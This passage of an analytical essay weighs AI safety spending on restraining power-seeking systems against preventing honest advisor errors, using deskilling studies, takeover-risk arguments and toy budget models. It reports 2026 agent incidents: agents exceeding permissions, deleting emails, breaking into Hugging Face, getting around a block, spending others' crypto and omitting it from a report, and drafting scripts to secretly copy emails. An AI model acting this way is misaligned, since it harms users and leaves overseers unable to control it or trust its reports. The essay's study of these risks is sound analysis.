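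The EU has postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. High-risk uses include policing, hiring and critical infrastructure, but using a general chatbot to draft a ministry's vaccination plan may not count. None of these American, nuclear or European rules sets a maximum acceptable chance of error or requires an estimate made without AI.

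### When nobody can check without the AI

An independent estimate requires people who can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared 795 examinations from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

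Lost skill is one explanation, but the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, they found growths in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the earlier rate. That suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, because it would be odd for AI assistance to make experienced doctors worse.

Randomised trials give clearer evidence, but they measure how well people learn a skill rather than whether they lose one. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, published in 2025, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software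 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who did not. If beginners learn less, an institution can run out of people able to check the AI even if its present experts keep their skills.

Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is maintaining the skills of its AI users or monitoring how AI affects those skills. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on the subject published in March 2026, said that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. He added that AI-written text hides clues about its author that readers use to judge the text.

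An institution can lose skill without noticing. Reliably detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent takes about 800 cases before the fall and 800 after, which is 16 years of cases each for an office that handles 50 grave questions a year. Suppose the advisor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and reviewers who used to catch 80 per cent of its errors now catch 60 per cent. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. If acting on a wrong answer would lose 50 times what acting on a right one would gain, the institution should act only when that share is below about 2 per cent. It should therefore stop acting on advice that was good enough before, even though the advisor has not changed.

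Airlines had a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. An office could likewise set aside a random tenth of its routine questions for staff to answer without AI, and compare the results. Hospitals could use recorded examinations for this, so that no patient goes without AI that might help. If nobody on the staff can still answer a question unaided, the institution has lost its independent estimate and should take only reversible steps until it finds someone outside who can provide one.

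## Dividing safety effort between limiting power and preventing error

A government or charity that funds AI safety work has to divide its money between restraining systems that might seek power and preventing honest mistakes. Many researchers would spend most of it on restraint, mainly because people can usually find and correct an honest mistake. That is true of most advice but not of some of the gravest decisions.

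### Why many researchers put power first

A power-seeking system may resist correction by hiding its aims, copying itself or fighting back, which a mistaken advisor does not do. According to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, humanity could not reverse a loss of control to far more capable systems. After most errors, people are still in charge and can learn from what went wrong.

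Safeguards also work better against accidents than against opponents. If checks cover 99 per cent of the ways a system could do harm, a random error gets past them about one time in 100, but a system that searches for the gap may get through every time. Ordinary testing can therefore remove most of the danger from mistakes, while protecting against an opponent requires closing nearly every gap.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues make a similar argument in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. A misaligned AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while a system making a mistake does not know that a short sequence of its outputs will cause harm. Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power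 grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be "significantly less likely" than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they add that this is partly because they count only harm to humanity as a whole as severe. Their paper leaves mistakes out of scope but lists four remedies: more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check whether an AI's actions are safe, and staged deployment.

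The human record is weaker support than it seems. No nuclear war has started by mistake in the 77 years since a second country tested the bomb, but by the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 4 per cent. The definition of a mistake is also narrow, since "a short sequence of outputs" excludes a year of research built on a false assumption. But Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that an "instinctive" bias learned in training counts as misalignment. Some of the convincing but wrong answers produced by training on human ratings may therefore fall within their scope.

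Anca Dragan, one of the paper's authors, also treats accidents as a separate category in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Her example is an AI with the power to make very consequential decisions, not an advisor whose answer a person carries out.

DeepMind's safety team left such advisors out of its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of ways misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In one scenario it covered, by the researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems fail by "intentionally" doing something people do not want, rather than by not knowing what to do in an unfamiliar situation. The team also considered only dangers with a mainly technical cause, which excluded poor human decisions about how to use AI. A catastrophe caused by a government acting on an honest wrong answer falls outside both limits, so its absence from the survey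 is no evidence that the danger is small.

### Why error may deserve more

Honest error can cause a disaster without any AI system outwitting or overpowering people. One critic of DeepMind's survey argued that stories about deceptive, power-seeking AI include assumptions that a disaster does not need, so simpler stories should get more probability. A member of the team replied that the simplest story is "doom happens", which does not help anyone prevent it. The team member's personal guess was that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not.

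The team member's other reason was practical. If an AI knows that it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers can try to extract that knowledge. An honestly mistaken advisor has no such knowledge, so this research would not reveal its error. Deception is therefore easier to study in this way, but that does not make error less common.

The best argument for putting more effort into preventing error is that feedback helps only if it arrives in time. A hospital that finds a wrong dose after ten patients can protect the next thousand, but no one gets a second try after starting a war or releasing a self-spreading organism.

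In alignment research, a wrong safety assessment can lead to the release of a system that seeks power, so money spent on catching errors there also helps prevent power-seeking.

### Doubts about the argument from power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether anyone has shown that advanced AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree. The usual argument starts from the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that this does not show that an agent would pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, since he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The argument also requires that the agent seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent that pursues some power may not want that much.

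He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent can move into a room that offers further choices or into a shutdown state that it can never leave. Under most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the possible states, the agent does better by keeping its options open, so most such agents would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there, so developers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. If this solution sounds absurd, then counting options is a poor guide to what a trained agent would want. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her does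 not have that preference just because of a lucky draw from all possible orderings of preferences.

These arguments concern motives, not accuracy, so they do not show that advisor error is likely. Suppose someone puts the risk from power-seeking at 10 per cent and the risk from honest error at 1 per cent, then reads Thorstad and lowers the first figure to 1 per cent. Error now makes up half of the total risk instead of an eleventh, though its probability has not changed. The reader might reasonably move some money to preventing error, or out of AI safety. Thorstad mentions poverty, global health and climate change as causes that his doubts may make relatively more attractive.

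One of his points suggests that some errors will become rarer. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. An advisor that understands instructions this well is less likely to recommend a terrible plan because of a badly worded question.

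### A toy model of where the money should go

Wentworth, who thinks plausible but wrong research is the likeliest path to catastrophe, divided the future into an early stage with AI of roughly human ability and a later one with superintelligence. A commenter put invented numbers on the two stages:

- The early stage has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from scheming AI. A billion dollars spent on controlling such systems cuts it to 5 per cent.
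- The later stage has a 99 per cent risk. A billion dollars spent on alignment research cuts it to 98 per cent.

Humanity must get through both stages to survive, so its chance of survival is (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk), or 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 per cent. Spending on the early stage raises this to 0.95 per cent, and spending on the later stage raises it to 1.8 per cent. The second gain is 18 times as large, although the commenter thought both were worth the money.

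The commenter chose these figures by assuming that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either stage. A chance of survival *s* then becomes 2s/(1 + s), which nearly doubles a 1 per cent chance but raises a 90 per cent chance only to about 95 per cent. Money therefore always does more good at the more dangerous stage. This ranking comes from the assumption, not from evidence about either kind of work, and can change with other inputs.

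| Assumed effect of the money | Survival with no spending | Spending on the early stage | Spending on the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk 10% → 5%, later risk 99% → 98% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| Early risk 10% → 5%, later risk 99% → 98.98% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 0.92% |
| Early risk 10% → 5%, later risk 10% → 5% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Early risk 10% → 5%, later risk 20% → 19% | 72% | 76% | 72.9% |
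| Early risk 10% → 5%, later risk equally likely to be 99% → 98% or 10% → 5% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 43.7% |

The last row describes a funder who is unsure whether superintelligence is almost certainly fatal. For this funder, the advantage of later-stage spending shrinks from 18 times to about 1.2 times, because nearly all the chance of survival comes from the case in which the later risk is low.

The later catastrophe is also a takeover by a system that nobody managed to align, and Wentworth expects a research error to allow it, so the two stages do not separate power from error. To include honest mistakes in fields such as war and medicine, the model needs a third factor, (1 − error risk). Cutting the early risk from 10 to 5 per cent raises the chance of survival by 5.6 per cent of its previous value, while cutting the error risk from 2 to 1 per cent raises it by 1 per cent. If so many people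 already work on control that the next billion dollars lowers the early risk only to 9.5 per cent, the gain there falls to 0.6 per cent and reducing error becomes the better choice.

It is usually best to divide a budget between limiting power and preventing error. If power-seeking carries a risk of 8 per cent and honest error a risk of 2 per cent, and each unit of money halves the risk it is spent on, the first two units should go to limiting power and the rest should be split evenly. A funder with ten units would spend six on limiting power and four on preventing error.

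Nobody has measured any of these inputs. 80,000 Hours reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's argument put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent.

### Whether agents will replace advisors

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. An agent does not have to wait for a human to approve each step. It is also better at finding answers because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. 80,000 Hours says that keeping a person involved may eventually make results worse, and cites evidence from chess and medical diagnosis that AI can perform better alone than paired with a human. If pure advisors are only temporary, money spent on them may soon be wasted.

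In some fields, such as nuclear weapons, law or politics will probably keep humans making the decisions for a long time. In others, replacing advisors with agents does not remove the danger of error. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of an advisor's mistakes and a company then lets the system act without review, the system must make one-tenth as many mistakes to keep the number of harmful ones the same. Agents also advise people, who read their reports and decide what to do next.

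Power limits are more useful against an agent's errors than against an advisor's. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed her large inbox, and it began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The cause looks like an honest error, but read-only access to her email would have prevented the deletions.

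### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

The year's incidents are the strongest recent evidence for limiting power. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2 per cent of thousands of test runs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying the actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. In the same article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

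By October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, an agent assigned to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. The agent kept its access after the changes were undone, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell the evaluators. In another, an agent got around a block and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website.

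In a third case, from June, a single act was both a misjudgement and a breach of permission. An agent needed coins for a test network, where they have no monetary value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how the agent searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, reasoned that the money in them was "effectively abandoned", and spent some. The agent's final report did not mention where the coins came from. OpenAI said the model had relied on its own view of the likely harm instead of getting the owner's permission.

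In Thorstad's example, GPT-4o gave the right moral answer to a hypothetical question, but this agent raised the ethical question itself and went ahead anyway. A model's account of what it would do is therefore weak evidence of how it will act. But the agents in these cases seem to have gone past their limits to finish a task. None of the cases shows an agent seeking lasting power over people, which Thorstad says the catastrophe argument must establish.

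It can also be hard to tell an error from a misaligned goal. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, says it is a judgement call whether a language model's failure is specification gaming (meeting the literal instruction in an unintended way) or a lack of ability. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

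These incidents cannot show whether power-seeking or honest error is the greater danger, because a list of unauthorised actions leaves out wrong advice. In the ship case, the chatbot answered an analyst's question and, as far as anyone knows, exceeded no permission. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes a security executive who thinks an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while someone is chatting with it. He is probably right, but the chat can still produce a false report.

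The incidents also weaken the claim that feedback catches errors quickly. OpenAI discovered the coin case on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, even though it had the agent's records. A ministry that acts on wrong advice may have no records to search.

### Whether more capable AI will solve the problem

Shah and colleagues list making AI more capable as the first remedy for mistakes. Scores on tests of factual knowledge and forecasting have risen steeply since 2025, which suggests that this works.

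The number of disasters depends on how often people use AI advice as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose institutions face 10,000 grave decisions a year and at first use AI for 1,000 of them. Use triples every year until it covers them all, while the error rate starts at 8 per cent and halves every year.

| Year | Decisions using AI | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
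| 2 | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |

In this example, greater capability eventually removes most of the danger, but only after the danger has more than doubled. The first years matter most if the errors are irreversible. The later decline in danger depends on accuracy improving as fast on grave decisions as on ordinary tests. Developers can improve a model quickly where they can check its answers, but they often cannot check forecasts of war or judgements about the safety of future AI. Automation bias may also grow as the system improves.

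Making an advisor more capable so that it makes fewer errors would also make it more dangerous if it sought power. Some ways of improving advice avoid most of this added danger. For example, teaching a model to give accurate probabilities, or to decline questions it cannot answer, makes its advice safer without adding much to its ability to take over a computer network.

### Work that serves one aim or both

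Much of the safety work that 80,000 Hours and Shah and colleagues recommend helps against both dangers, though not always equally.

| Work | Against power-seeking | Against honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switches, hidden traps that raise an alarm, protection of model files from theft | Yes | Very little |
| Isolated computers and narrow permissions | Yes | Yes for agents, very little for advisors |
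| Debate and other help for human judges | Yes, if it works against a system that tries to cheat | Yes |
| Automatic graders that notice forbidden methods | Yes | Yes, if they also notice faulty reasoning |
| Reading signals inside a model | May reveal hidden aims | May reveal doubts that the model does not state |
| Staged release | Yes, while people can still withdraw the system | Yes, if the harm appears early |
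| Keeping staff able to work without AI | Yes, because they can afford to switch it off | Yes |
| Calibration, source labels and human estimates made before reading the AI's answer | Very little | Yes |

Better graders would serve both aims. In the hospital-bed case, another AI model graded the agent's answers and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Financiarul quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's hypothesis about the Hugging Face break-in, that a grader rewards cheating it fails to detect, which makes cheating more likely next time. A grader would likewise reinforce faulty arguments it fails to detect.

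Preserving human skills also helps both to prevent error and to limit AI's power. 80,000 Hours warns that people may be unable to shut down AI systems without economic collapse once those systems do most of the work. A hospital whose doctors can still diagnose patients without AI can check the system's answers and turn it off.

Companies have a commercial reason to improve accuracy on questions their customers ask every day. They have less reason to pay for tests on rare but serious questions, or for keeping customers' staff able to work without the product, so public and charitable money may do more good there. It is hard to say how neglected this work is. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on AI safety and estimates that a few thousand now work on major AI risks, but neither figure separates work on error from work on power.

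The right division also depends on how an organization uses AI. A company that runs agents with live internet access should prioritize permissions, monitoring and a working off switch, since its systems can do damage before anyone reads their output. A ministry whose staff only ask a chatbot questions gains little from those measures and should spend more on independent estimates, source checks and trials.
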